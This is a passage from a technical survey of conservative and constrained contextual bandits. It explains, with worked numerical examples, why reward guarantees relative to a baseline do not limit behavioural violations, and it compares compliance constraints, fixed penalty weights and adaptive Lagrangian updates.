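A conservative bandit's guarantee to stay near a trusted baseline concerns reward, so it doesn't imply that the bandit breaks behavioural constraints about as rarely as the baseline does. A policy can match or exceed the baseline's reward with quite different actions, including ones that the baseline never takes.

### Near in reward, far in action

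In the running example, the baseline A breaks the constraint in 1% of rounds and earns 0.50 per round, while C breaks it in 30% and earns 0.80. Conservative UCB checks only the reward. By the earlier calculation, it returns to A in at most about 1,520 of the 100,000 rounds. It also tries B at most about 796 times, because after that the upper end of B's confidence interval is below 0.80 and so below the upper end of C's. It plays C in every other round. As long as the confidence intervals hold, the expected number of violations is therefore at least 29,350, compared with 1,000 for always playing A. In longer runs, the violation rate approaches 30%.

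The reward guarantee holds throughout. The expected total reward is at least 79,400, and the constraint with α = 0.1 required only 45,000. An operator who monitors only reward would consider the deployment successful.

The reward guarantee sets only a floor, so a system can earn 60% more than the baseline and still satisfy it. Adding a ceiling on reward wouldn't prevent behavioural violations either. Suppose a fourth action earns exactly 0.50 and always breaks the behavioural constraint. A system that plays it in every round matches the baseline's expected reward and commits 100,000 violations.

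A conservative bandit's constraint protects its total reward, so it does not discourage recommending a forbidden film that the child loves, which raises that total. This is why Balakrishnan and colleagues, who want to rule out certain actions altogether, call conservative bandits "fundamentally different" from their work.

A reward guarantee does limit violations where low reward is itself the harm. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, want a recommender to avoid items that users extremely dislike. If the reward measures how much users like an item, a floor on reward limits such recommendations directly. Most operators have other concerns too, and some check them separately. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) requires a new policy to raise yield by at least 0.5% over the logged baseline and to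 keep at least 97% of the baseline's clicks. The click requirement would be redundant if meeting the yield requirement ensured that it was met.

### Restricting the actions themselves

A reward guarantee does not by itself limit behavioural violations, but an operator can limit them by removing forbidden actions before learning starts, restricting how often the learner departs from the baseline's choices, or applying the baseline test to compliance instead of reward.

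Removing unsafe actions is the simplest method. If C is removed, the learner can't play it, and any bandit algorithm will do. The worst remaining action then limits the violations. In the running example that is B, with at most 4,000 violations in 100,000 rounds, which is within the budget of 5,000 but four times the baseline's figure. The operator has to know in advance which actions to remove in which contexts. An imperfect filter does more damage than its error rate suggests, because a learner that maximises reward will find the contexts where C is still available and play it there. If the filter fails to remove C in 5% of contexts and the learner plays B in the rest, the expected violation rate is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.053 per round, which is over the budget of 0.05.

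The second repair limits the total variation distance between the learner's policy and the baseline. In a given context, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action. A distance of 0.02 means that the learner has moved 2% of the probability from the baseline's choices to other actions. At worst, this 2% moves from actions that never break the constraint to actions that always do, so the probability of a violation rises by at most 2 percentage points. In the running example, that probability would be at most 0.03, or 3,000 violations in 100,000 rounds. Moving the 2% from A to C would produce about 1,580 violations.

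Limiting the distance from the baseline also protects reward. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.02 can lower the expected reward by at most 0.02 per round. With a baseline reward of 0.50, the policy then satisfies the conservative constraint for α = 0.04 without any check. However, satisfying the reward constraint does not limit the distance. A system that plays C in every round satisfies the constraint, but its distance from the baseline is 1, the largest possible.

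Under this limit, the learner can hardly improve on the baseline. With 2% of its choices free, it can raise the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.506. An operator who knew nothing about the costs of B and C could allow a distance of 0.04 and still be sure of staying within the 0.05 budget, but the reward would be at most 0.512, compared with 0.608 for the best policy within the budget. The limit restricts B as tightly as C, even though B would be acceptable in every round.

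The limit also has to hold in each context. If the limit of 0.02 applies only to the average and one viewer in five is a child, the learner could follow the baseline for all adults and depart from it in 10% of its choices for children. The children's risk could then rise by 10 percentage points.

### The baseline test applied to compliance

The third repair keeps the conservative algorithm but constrains compliance instead of reward. An action's compliance is 1 minus its expected cost, so A has a compliance of 0.99, B 0.96 and C 0.70. After every round, the learner's total compliance must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's.

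With α = 0.05, the minimum after 100,000 rounds is 0.95 × 99,000 = 94,050. The learner may therefore commit up to 5,950 expected violations, almost six times the baseline's 1,000. If the baseline's violation rate is v, the permitted rate is v + α(1 − v). For a baseline that rarely breaks the constraint, this is roughly v + α, so α is added to the baseline's violation rate rather than multiplying it. Staying within the budget of 0.05 requires α ≈ 0.0404, and allowing at most twice the baseline's violations requires α ≈ 0.0101.

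For the same α, the rule is much stricter when written in terms of violations. If the total expected number of violations may be at most 1.05 times the baseline's, the limit is 1,050. The learner also can't try an action that might always break the constraint until round 1,980, whereas the compliance rule allows this from round 20.

Both rules are cumulative, so the learner can build up a surplus in baseline rounds, as it could with reward. Under the compliance rule, each round of A adds 0.99 − 0.9405 = 0.0495, so the surplus is 2,475 after 50,000 rounds. An action that always breaks the constraint uses up 0.9405 per round, so the rule then permits it for 2,631 rounds in a row. If the learner plays C instead, each round uses up 0.2405, so the surplus lasts for about 10,290 rounds, and the rule is satisfied after each of them.

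Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, observed this kind of offsetting in simulation. Their application is video upload at Facebook, where higher quality means larger files and more failed uploads. The reward is quality, and reliability must be protected relative to the existing policy. They worry that a cumulative limit would leave reliability unchanged for low-quality videos and reduce it for high-quality ones.

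They adapted CLUCB2, the variant of CLUCB for an unknown baseline, by applying its test to the second, protected metric instead of the reward. In a problem with 100 actions, they compared a cumulative version with one that tested each choice separately. For the larger values of α, the cumulative version learned policies that broke the limit on individual choices more than 40% of the time. Its guarantee covered only the cumulative total, and it met that constraint by mixing actions that were good and bad on the protected metric. The version with separate tests always complied, but it hardly departed from the baseline and had much higher regret.

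Their own algorithm draws one model at random from those that fit the data, and plays the action with the highest reward among those that pass the test under that model. It had low regret, and its final policies mostly respected the individual limit. But it has no worst-case check, so it occasionally broke the limit at every α they tried. They leave a proof about its violations to future work.

### Why the safety proof transfers and the regret proof does not

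CLUCB's safety argument applies to compliance almost unchanged if the learner observes compliance after each choice and has a valid confidence set for the compliance weights. As before, the argument holds however the learner selects its candidate.

The regret proof does depend on how CLUCB selects its candidate action. Kazerouni and colleagues limit the number of baseline rounds by showing that trials eventually make up for their early losses. If the confidence set is valid, the candidate's optimistic reward is at least as high as the true reward of the best action, and therefore of the baseline. A trial can then fall short of the baseline by no more than the uncertainty in the learner's estimate, which shrinks with experience.

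When the learner chooses by reward and tests for compliance, its optimistic estimate and its test use different signals. C's compliance is 0.29 below A's, and more data will only confirm this. If the algorithm still checks one candidate and otherwise plays the baseline, as CLUCB does, it will propose C in practically every round once it has learned the rewards. The reserve permits C in about 17% of rounds, so the learner plays A in the other 83%. It earns about 0.551 per round and ignores B, which would earn 0.60 and pass the test every time. The best policy with the same compliance plays B with C mixed in 7.5% of the time and earns 0.615. Regret against that policy grows in proportion to T, reaching about 6,400 after 100,000 rounds and 64,000 after a million.

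Checking all actions instead of one, as Daulton and colleagues do in their adaptation, solves the problem in this example. The learner plays C when the reserve allows it and B when it doesn't, which leads to the best mix. In general, though, the highest-reward action that passes the check may not be the best use of the reserve, because another action might earn slightly less and use far less of it.

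CLUCB's test can also fail when the signal stays the same but the feedback changes. In a duelling bandit, the learner shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) proves that using the unchanged test in this setting can lead to regret proportional to T, even if the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly. Comparisons reveal differences in utility, so the learner may never determine the total utility that the test requires.

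Their own constraint replaces utility with an item's probability of beating the best item available, and scores each pair by its better member. Any pair that includes the baseline's item therefore satisfies the constraint, whatever the other item is. This lets the learner gather information in rounds when it has to fall back on the baseline. But if an item is forbidden for reasons separate from users' preferences, the learner could show it next to the baseline's item in every round without breaking the constraint.

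The operator may also not know the baseline's compliance, particularly if nobody recorded violations before. The learner then has to estimate both sides of the test. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, points out that bounding each side separately can count the same estimation error twice. Suppose the baseline's compliance is between 0.93 and 0.99, and a candidate's is always 0.01 lower. Separate worst cases compare 0.92 for the candidate with a requirement of 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so the candidate fails. But the candidate's compliance is 0.92 only if the baseline's is 0.93, and the candidate exceeds 95% of the baseline's compliance at every value in the range. Cheng's test therefore bounds the difference between the two sides, and in his experiments the learner fell back on the baseline much less often. His paper applies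 the test to reward, but the same arithmetic works for compliance.

### Baseline constraints in every round

A direct way to stop the learner from saving up slack is to make it meet the constraint separately in each round. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) set a floor somewhat below the baseline's expected reward and require the expected reward of every action to be above it with high probability. The gap between the baseline and the floor is the most expected reward, relative to the baseline, that the learner can give up to explore in that round, and any unused part doesn't carry over.

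An untried action might earn far less than the floor, so the learner can't play it on its own. In this setting the actions form a continuous region, such as combinations of treatments in different proportions, so the learner can blend two actions into one. At first it plays the baseline blended with a small share ρ of a randomly chosen action, with ρ low enough that even the worst action wouldn't pull the blend below the floor. In the simulation the baseline earned 2.24 and the floor was 80% of that, which is 0.448 lower. Two actions could differ in reward by at most 2, so the random action could make up to 22.4% of the blend.

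As the learner gains information, it can replace the baseline in the blend with an action whose lowest plausible reward is at least as high. It plays the best-looking action unblended once that action's lowest plausible reward is above the floor and the data cover all directions of the feature space well enough. In 250 simulated runs, the algorithm never went below the floor, whereas CLUCB went below it early on, as its cumulative constraint allows. Staying above the floor made the algorithm's regret grow faster at the beginning.

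Moradipari and colleagues use the same kind of blend with a floor of (1 − α) times the baseline's reward. They prove that the number of blended rounds grows only with log T, whereas Khezeli and Bitar's bound grows with √T. Total regret is still of order √T up to logarithms in both papers. But learning is slow when ρ is small, because the information from a blended round shrinks with ρ², and ρ is proportional to α. If the baseline is nearly optimal, halving α multiplies the leading term of Moradipari and colleagues' bound on blended rounds by 16, compared with a factor of 4 for CLUCB.

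The published constants are also very conservative. In one of their examples, with two features, α = 0.2 and a baseline reward of 0.50, the rule for leaving the blended phase would require about 31,000 blended rounds even under favourable assumptions. Yet they report rising rewards within the first 3,000 rounds, so the simulation apparently used a looser rule. This doesn't undermine the safety guarantee, which depends on the confidence set and the size of ρ. The rule for leaving the phase is needed only for the regret proof.

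Both papers set the floor on reward, as does *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), which applies it to several related tasks. Such a floor would not stop a learner from choosing C, because C's reward is above it in every round. A per-round floor helps limit behavioural violations only if it is set on compliance.

In the running example, the learner can't blend actions, but it can randomise between them. Suppose it plays A with probability 1 − ρ and an untried action with probability ρ. If the untried action always breaks the constraint, the expected compliance is 0.99(1 − ρ), which is at least 0.9405 when ρ is at most 0.05. The learner can therefore try a new action in one round out of twenty on average, the same rate at which the cumulative rule permits trials with no compliance. Unlike the cumulative rule, the per-round constraint doesn't let the learner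 save up trials. This rules out the sequence of 2,631 certain violations and keeps each user's expected risk at or below 0.0595, but the expected total over 100,000 rounds can still reach 5,950. A per-round baseline constraint spreads the permitted violations evenly, and reducing their number requires a smaller α.

Moradipari and colleagues extend their method to a constraint on a separate signal. The learner keeps one confidence set for the reward and another for the constrained signal, and plays only actions that satisfy the constraint for all weights in the second set. The safety guarantee again carries over. Their regret bound, however, assumes that the action with the highest reward complies at least as well as the baseline. The running example violates this assumption, since C has the highest reward but a compliance of 0.70. The bound cannot cover this example because they measure regret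 against the action with the highest reward. The best policy with a compliance of 0.9405 earns 0.615 per round, so any learner that meets the constraint in every round loses at least 0.185 per round against C. Methods that set a per-round limit on a separate cost avoid this problem by comparing the learner only with policies that respect the limit.

### When the baseline itself breaks the constraint

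All of these repairs except the removal of actions judge the learner against the baseline's behaviour. If the existing system breaks the constraint in 20% of rounds, its compliance is 0.80, and a compliance test with α = 0.05 permits a violation rate of 24%. Even with α = 0, the learner could break the constraint in 20,000 of 100,000 rounds and still pass the test. A learner that falls back on this baseline when in doubt breaks the constraint in one of every five such rounds, and a long period of caution produces more violations than a quick switch to B would.

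A baseline can also look acceptable on average but fail a particular group. The recommender from the first section shows an unsuitable film to 21% of children and 1% of adults. At α = 0.05, a test that compares each choice with the baseline's choice for the same viewer permits rates of about 25% for children and 6% for adults. Daulton and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of constraint perpetuates any unfairness in the baseline, though it limits how much worse things can get.

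An absolute limit avoids inheriting the baseline's faults, but if the baseline exceeds the limit, a safe action must come from somewhere else. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) assumes a baseline that meets a fixed threshold in every context, such as a conservative treatment whose risk doctors already know, and its algorithm explores by mixing other actions with that baseline. Some applications have an obvious candidate for a safe action, such as sending no notification. In others, every available action may exceed the limit the operator wants to set, as when a patient needs some treatment and every option carries a substantial risk.

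## Fixed penalty weights: blending reward and constraint scores

A penalty method scores each action by taking its expected reward and subtracting its expected violations multiplied by a weight, which the operator sets in advance. It then plays the action with the highest score. Because the method does not enforce the limit, it can choose an action even when every available action exceeds the limit. The number of violations depends on both the weight and how much reward the violating actions earn, so a fixed weight controls violations less well than it seems to.

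### Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling

Balakrishnan and colleagues built their film recommender this way. In the teaching phase of their algorithm, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS), the learner picks an action in each of N rounds and finds out whether that action is allowed. Once in use, the learner observes only rewards.

Thompson sampling is a way of exploring by chance. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the unknown weights of a linear model, draws one set of weights from it in each round and plays the action that looks best under that draw. An action with little data gets very different values from one draw to the next, so it sometimes comes out on top. In use, BCTS draws both a reward and a compliance value for every action, and ranks the actions by

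w · (sampled reward) + (1 − w) · (sampled compliance).

The operator sets w, which the paper calls σ_online, between 0 (only the learned constraint counts) and 1 (only reward counts). The paper uses its constraint signal with opposite signs, since a high value raises an action's score here, but the definition of behavioural error sums the same signal to count violations. Below, a high value always means compliance, and an error is a round in which the system plays a forbidden action.

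Since compliance is 1 minus cost, the blend ranks actions in the same order as reward minus μ times cost, with μ = (1 − w)/w. The penalty for an action that is certain to violate the constraint is equivalent to one unit of reward at w = 0.5, three units at w = 0.25 and a third of a unit at w = 0.75.

Without constraint feedback, the distribution for compliance stays as wide as it was at the end of teaching, yet BCTS draws a new sample from it in every round. Suppose the teacher has labelled 100 examples of action C in the running example, the estimated violation rate of 0.30 is exactly right, and the draws have a standard deviation of 0.046, the usual standard error. At w = 0.5, B scores 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56, so C outranks it whenever C's sampled cost is below 0.24. If the other values are known, this happens in about 9.5% of rounds and raises the expected violations in 100,000 rounds from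 4,000 to about 6,500, over the budget of 5,000. BCTS would do better to use its average estimate for compliance, because random draws are worthwhile when the learner can learn from the outcome, and here it can't.

### Two theorems about regret

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two theorems about BCTS. Both bound regret, and neither bounds the number of errors, which they measure only in experiments.

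Theorem 1 compares the learner with the policy that earns the highest reward regardless of the constraint. With high probability, the regret is at most

w · f(T) + (1 − w) · G · T,

where f(T) is a bound for ordinary Thompson sampling that grows more slowly than T, and G depends on the weights of the reward and constraint models. The term proportional to T is hard to avoid, because a system that plays B instead of C gives up 0.20 in every round. But for large T the bound is lowest at w = 1, where the system ignores the constraint.

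The printed formula also appears to contain two errors. First, according to the paper, the bound reduces to the ordinary one when the two sets of weights are close. That would require G to depend on their difference, but the formula uses their sum. Second, the formula multiplies f(T) by the failure probability, so at w = 1 the bound would shrink to zero as the required certainty increased.

Theorem 2 uses a different comparison, the policy that ranks actions by their true values with some weight w\*. Its bound is

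max(w, w\*) · f(T) + max(1 − w, 1 − w\*) · f(N).

This formula can't hold in general when w and w\* differ. With w\* = 1, the comparison policy always plays C. A learner with w = 0.5 and an accurate constraint plays B and loses 0.20 per round, so its total loss eventually exceeds any bound that grows more slowly than T. The formula is also doubtful when the weights agree. At w = w\* = 0 it depends only on N, but a learner with a badly learned constraint would repeat its mistakes for as long as the system ran.

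### The experiments with films and warfarin

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues had already demonstrated the recommender with an interactive interface in *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (2018). For the full test, they took 100 users and 1,000 films from MovieLens, a public collection of ratings, and filled in the missing ratings with predictions. They gave each user a random age and made a table of the genres each age group could see. A film was forbidden if any of its genres was forbidden. The films were the contexts and the users were the actions, so the system picked a user for each film.

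The table below gives the results over 50,000 rounds after 50,000 teaching examples, averaged over five runs. The learner gathered the examples either by Thompson sampling or by choosing actions at random. Regret is the average reward lost per round compared with the best action, whether or not it is allowed. In the last row, the system has access to the constraint and masks all forbidden actions.

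| w | μ | Errors (Thompson sampling) | Regret (Thompson sampling) | Errors (random) | Regret (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 322 | 0.288 | 1 | 0.289 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 349 | 0.242 | 7 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 525 | 0.224 | 200 | 0.205 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 2,198 | 0.212 | 2,582 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0 | 23,390 | 0.182 | 27,541 | 0.182 |
| Known constraint | – | 0 | 0.220 | 0 | 0.222 |

The weight doesn't explain the errors in the first three rows, even though the figures look like a smooth trade-off between reward and errors. The constraint is a yes-or-no rule, and rewards are between 0 and 1. A forbidden action can therefore gain at most 1 in reward over an allowed one, and for w up to 0.5 the penalty cancels or outweighs that gain. With accurate compliance values, the system would make almost no errors at these weights. Even at w = 0, where reward has no influence, there are 322 errors. These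 come from the learned constraint, and no choice of weight would remove them.

Gathering more examples by Thompson sampling did not reliably reduce errors. At w = 0, there were 787 errors with 5,000 examples, 224 with 75,000 and 489 with 100,000. With random examples, errors fell steadily to zero. Thompson sampling probably did worse because it favors allowed actions even during teaching, so it collects few examples of forbidden ones. At w = 0.5, however, errors stayed between 200 and 266 beyond 10,000 random examples. The linear model probably prevented further improvement, since a weighted sum of genres can only approximate a rule under which one forbidden genre is as bad as two.

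The second test was on dosing warfarin, a drug against blood clots. The system received 39 features of a patient and chose no dose or a low, medium or high one, earning a reward for the correct level. Balakrishnan and colleagues added two features at random and prohibited any dose for patients who had both. With 50,000 examples gathered by Thompson sampling, the system made 93 errors in 20,000 rounds at w = 0, 2,705 at w = 0.25, 4,941 at w = 0.5 and 5,142 at w = 1. With 75,000 examples, the errors at w = 0.25 rose to 4,752. The article's text gives about 1,500 errors at w = 0.25, but its table lists that figure for 5,000 examples.

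Random examples again gave better results at w = 0.25, where the system nearly complied with the rule, making 183 errors. At the next weight, w = 0.5, it made 4,173 errors and broke the rule for most of the patients the rule protected. Accurate compliance values would have prevented this too, since withholding the drug is always allowed for these patients and the reward for a dose is at most 1. The linear model may again be part of the cause. If the two added features are each present in half of the patients, independently of each other, the best linear fit gives a prohibited dose a compliance of 0.25 instead of 0.

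### Where the choice switches

In the running example, violations are a matter of probability, and the weight has a direct effect even when the system knows every value exactly. It plays the action with the highest reward minus μ times cost:

| μ | w | Action played | Expected reward per round | Expected violations in 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.77 | above 0.565 | C | 0.80 | 30,000 |
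| 0.77 to 3.33 | 0.231 to 0.565 | B | 0.60 | 4,000 |
| above 3.33 | below 0.231 | A | 0.50 | 1,000 |

C and B tie at μ = 0.20/0.26, or about 0.77, and B and A tie at 0.10/0.03, or about 3.33. No weight yields exactly the permitted rate of 5%. An operator who lowered μ from 3.3 to 0.78 would see no change, but lowering it slightly further, to 0.76, would raise the violation rate from 4% to 30%. If rewards and costs differ between contexts, the switches happen at different weights and the overall rate changes more gradually, but the rate within each context still jumps.

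At the penalty weight where B and C tie, every mix of the two has the same score. The best policy within the budget, which chooses C in 3.8% of rounds and B in the rest, is one of these mixes, but so is C alone. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that when there is a single reward to maximise, at least one optimal policy always doesn't randomise. If a constrained problem can be solved only by randomising, no blend of its signals into one reward can have the constrained solution as its only optimum.

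*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and should otherwise stay in a neutral place as much as possible. The agent has to pass through the neutral place to get from one region to the other. If one region has the higher weight, the agent has no reason to visit the other. If both regions have the same weight as the neutral place, every policy scores the same. No fixed weights make the agent divide its time as required.

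In the running example the missing mix matters little, since B alone earns 0.60 per round instead of 0.608. An operator may even prefer B because, as the blog post points out, randomising is hard to defend to a customer who asks why chance determined what they saw. The jump to C is a much bigger problem, because a modest mistake can cause it.

Suppose the learner estimates C's violation rate at 0.20 instead of 0.30. At w = 0.5, C's blended score is then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.80, and B's is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.78. The system plays C and commits 30,000 violations instead of 4,000. Any estimate below 0.24 has the same effect, and with 100 labelled examples of C, the chance of such an estimate is about 8%. BCTS would never correct the error, whereas a learner that observed its costs would soon do so, because playing C produces data about C.

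A change in reward can do the same. If C's reward rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the tie with B moves to μ = 1.15, and at w = 0.5 the system switches to C although neither the weight nor the risk has changed. The system also selects C at w = 0.5 if the operator records rewards on a scale from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, because all rewards become five times as large.

A fixed weight does provide one guarantee. An action can win only if its score is at least the baseline's, so its cost c and reward r satisfy

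c ≤ c_A + (r − r_A)/μ,

where c_A and r_A are the baseline's cost and reward. No action can earn more than 1, or 0.50 more than A. Keeping every conceivable action within the budget of 0.05 therefore requires μ ≥ 0.50/0.04 = 12.5, which means w below about 0.074. At that weight the system always plays A and gains nothing by learning. The guarantee also assumes exact values. If each estimated cost can be off by e, the limit on c rises by 2e, however large the weight.

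### A good action that no weight selects

Suppose the budget is 0.10 and a fourth action, D, has a reward of 0.62 and a violation probability of 0.10. D is the best single action within this budget. But D scores higher than B only if 0.62 − 0.10μ > 0.60 − 0.04μ, meaning μ is below 0.33, and higher than C only if μ is above 0.90. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a linear blend never selects D.

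On a plot of reward against cost, D is below the straight line from B to C. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such a point unsupported. No other single action is at least as good on both measures, but no penalty weight gives it the highest score. When all the intermediate options are unsupported, only the extremes can be selected, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows for trade-off curves that lie on the worse side of the line between their endpoints.

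This is a loss only if the system may not randomise. Playing B in 77% of rounds and C in 23% also has an expected cost of 0.10, and it earns 0.646, more than D. An operator who counts only total violations should prefer this mix. An operator who requires every action played to meet the limit needs D. Pacchiano and colleagues impose this requirement in their stricter version of the stage-wise constraint.

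The problem also occurs with a continuous range of options. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level. The best solution is the x at which sin x equals that level. If a penalty of c · sin x replaces the constraint, the minimum is at π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the constraint. For every c above 1, the minimum is at 0, where cos x is largest.

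### The shadow price and penalties on the excess

The value of μ at the tie, 0.77, is the budget's shadow price, λ\*, which is the reward gained per unit increase in the budget, measured at the best policy within the budget. With the original three actions, raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the system move another 3.8% of rounds from B to C. This raises the average reward per round by 0.0077, or 0.77 per unit of budget. For budgets between 0.01 and 0.04, the best policy mixes A and B, and the shadow price is 3.33.

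The operator can't look up the shadow price, because it depends on rewards and costs that the learner has yet to discover. Even knowing it would not be enough to single out the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues restate the textbook result that a convex problem's constrained solution also optimizes the weighted sum when the weight equals the shadow price. It is the only solution that does so if the objective is strictly curved. But a bandit's expected reward is linear in the probabilities of its actions, so other solutions tie with the constrained one.

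An exact penalty avoids the tie by charging only for the part of the expected cost above the budget. The system chooses the policy, which may be a mix of actions, with the highest

r − κ · max{0, c − b}.

With b = 0.05 and κ = 1, C alone scores 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, B scores 0.60 and the best mix scores 0.608, so the system chooses the mix. It makes the same choice at κ = 10, where a linear penalty would have made it choose A. But at κ = 0.5, C scores 0.675 and the system chooses it. The penalty has to be steeper than the shadow price of 0.77, but beyond that its size doesn't affect the best policy. A weight that adjusts during use also fails to prevent the system from choosing C if its upper limit is below 0.77.

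*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this equivalence for reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proves a version for the convex problem that defines each step of its method. Both theorems allow κ to equal the shadow price. But in a linear problem like the running example, κ must be strictly larger, because at equality C alone scores the same as the best mix.

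Exact penalties are also less sensitive to estimation errors. If the learner again estimates C's violation rate as 0.20 and κ is 10, it calculates that it can play C in 6.25% of rounds. The true expected cost is then 0.056, or about 5,625 violations. This is over the budget, but far below the 30,000 that the same error causes with the linear blend.

The operator has to apply the penalty to expected cost. If a system instead subtracts κ · max{0, cost − b} from each round's observed reward, the excess is 0.95 after a violation and 0 otherwise. On average this is a linear penalty with μ = 0.95κ, so it has all the problems of the linear blend.

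An exact penalty also needs a kink at the budget. In the running example, a smooth penalty on the squared excess with coefficient ρ leaves the expected cost 0.77/(2ρ) above the budget, or about 385 extra violations in 100,000 rounds at ρ = 100. *CSPO* (2026), on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients can amplify training noise and make the system too cautious. Exactness describes the best policy when the values are known, so it doesn't limit violations while the learner is still estimating them.

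### When a fixed weight is appropriate

A fixed weight is a sensible choice if the operator knows how much harm a violation does. Suppose each violation leads to a refund worth two units of reward. Then μ = 2 is the correct weight, the system plays B, and B's reward justifies the refunds for its 4,000 violations. If C became much more profitable, the operator would want the system to switch to it. A budget would be the wrong tool here, because each violation leads to the same refund whether the violation rate is above or below 5%.

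Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit mild preferences and measures without a clear threshold, where a strict limit would be more precise than the problem warrants. They are also simple, since any algorithm that maximises a reward can maximise a blend of reward and constraint scores. Penalties don't require a safe action to fall back on.

They criticize using fixed weights to enforce non-negotiable requirements, but not penalties on the excess over a limit. They object that in some cases no weight works, and that in others finding one takes a lot of work. In one test, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and the search for a suitable weight took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average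 at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70% gave an accuracy of 74%, against 84% for a method that aimed at the limit directly. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

Earlier experiments with simulated robots gave similar results. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) reports no single weight that worked well on all tasks. Weights of 0.1 or less often led to high reward and many violations, while weights from 1 to 100 usually led to lower reward and fewer violations.

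Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed weights weaken accountability. Anyone with the logs can check whether a system kept to a violation budget of 0.05, and raising the budget to 0.30 is a visible decision. A weight doesn't imply any particular violation rate, so lowering μ from 0.8 to 0.7 looks like routine tuning, even though it adds 26,000 violations in the running example. This seems to be their strongest objection for systems that make decisions about people, because it would apply even if a suitable weight were easy to find.

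They acknowledge that training with constrained methods can oscillate, and that a system that meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data, though the same is true of penalties.

Tuning the weight is more harmful for a deployed bandit than for a neural network in training, because every trial weight affects real users. Testing μ = 0.7 for 10,000 rounds would produce about 3,000 violations, compared with 400 at μ = 0.8. An operator who recorded the violations would find out which weight was too low. In the BCTS setting, which provides no constraint feedback, the operator would see only that the lower weight earned more reward.

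## Penalty weights that adjust to the constraint

An operator who tunes a penalty weight by hand raises it after too many violations and lowers it when the system has become needlessly cautious. Adaptive penalty methods adjust the weight automatically, usually after every round. They need to observe the cost of each action, so they can't be used in settings like that of Balakrishnan and colleagues, where feedback on the constraint ends with the teaching phase. However, they have proven limits on violations that don't require the operator to guess the right weight.

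### The Lagrangian update

The most common rule is

μₜ₊₁ = max{0, μₜ + η(cₜ − b)}.

Here cₜ is the expected cost in round t and η is a step size. In practice, the learner replaces cₜ with an estimate or the observed cost. The weight rises after a round in which the cost exceeds the budget and falls after a round in which it is below the budget. The update takes its name from the Lagrange multiplier, the term for such a weight in optimisation theory.

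Suppose the system in the running example knows all rewards and costs, so only the weight μ changes. In each round it plays the action that maximizes reward minus μ times cost. The weight starts at 0, and η is 0.5.

| Round | Weight μ | Action | Expected cost minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.125 | C | +0.25 |
| 7 | 0.75 | C | +0.25 |
| 8 | 0.875 | B | −0.01 |
| 29 | 0.77 | B | −0.01 |
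| 30 | 0.765 | C | +0.25 |
| 31 | 0.89 | B | −0.01 |

Each round of C raises the weight by 0.125. By round 8 the weight has passed about 0.769, where C and B tie, so the system switches to B. Since B is only 0.01 below the budget, the weight then falls by 0.005 per round, and the system plays B for 22 rounds before returning to C. From round 30 on, it repeats a 26-round cycle of one round of C and 25 of B.

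C's share is therefore 1/26, exactly its share in the best policy within the budget. No fixed weight singles out that mix, but the system reached it without being given the shadow price. If C's reward rose to 0.90, a system with a fixed weight of 1 would switch to C permanently, whereas here a few extra rounds of C would raise the weight to the value at which C ties again.

### Why the classical bound is on signed violation

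Each update adds η(cₜ − b) to the weight, and the floor at 0 can only make the weight larger. Starting from a weight of 0, this gives

Σ(cₜ − b) ≤ μ_{T+1}/η.

The left-hand side is the signed violation. In the example, the weight never exceeds 0.89, so the signed violation never exceeds 1.78, and the system commits about 5,002 expected violations in 100,000 rounds. The one-sided violation, which allows no offsetting, grows by 0.25 each time the system plays C. It reaches about 963 after 100,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to T.

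The update also limits regret. The system plays the policy with the highest value of r − μₜ(c − b). The best policy within the budget has a value at least as high as its reward, because its cost does not exceed b. The system can therefore earn less than that policy only in rounds when the system's cost is below the budget, and then by at most μₜ(b − cₜ). Squaring the update and summing over all rounds shows that the regret is at most ηT/2.

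A small step thus lowers the bound on regret but slows the reaction to violations. With η = 1/√T, or about 0.003 for 100,000 rounds, the system in the example would start with about 973 rounds of C, exceeding the budget by a total of 243.

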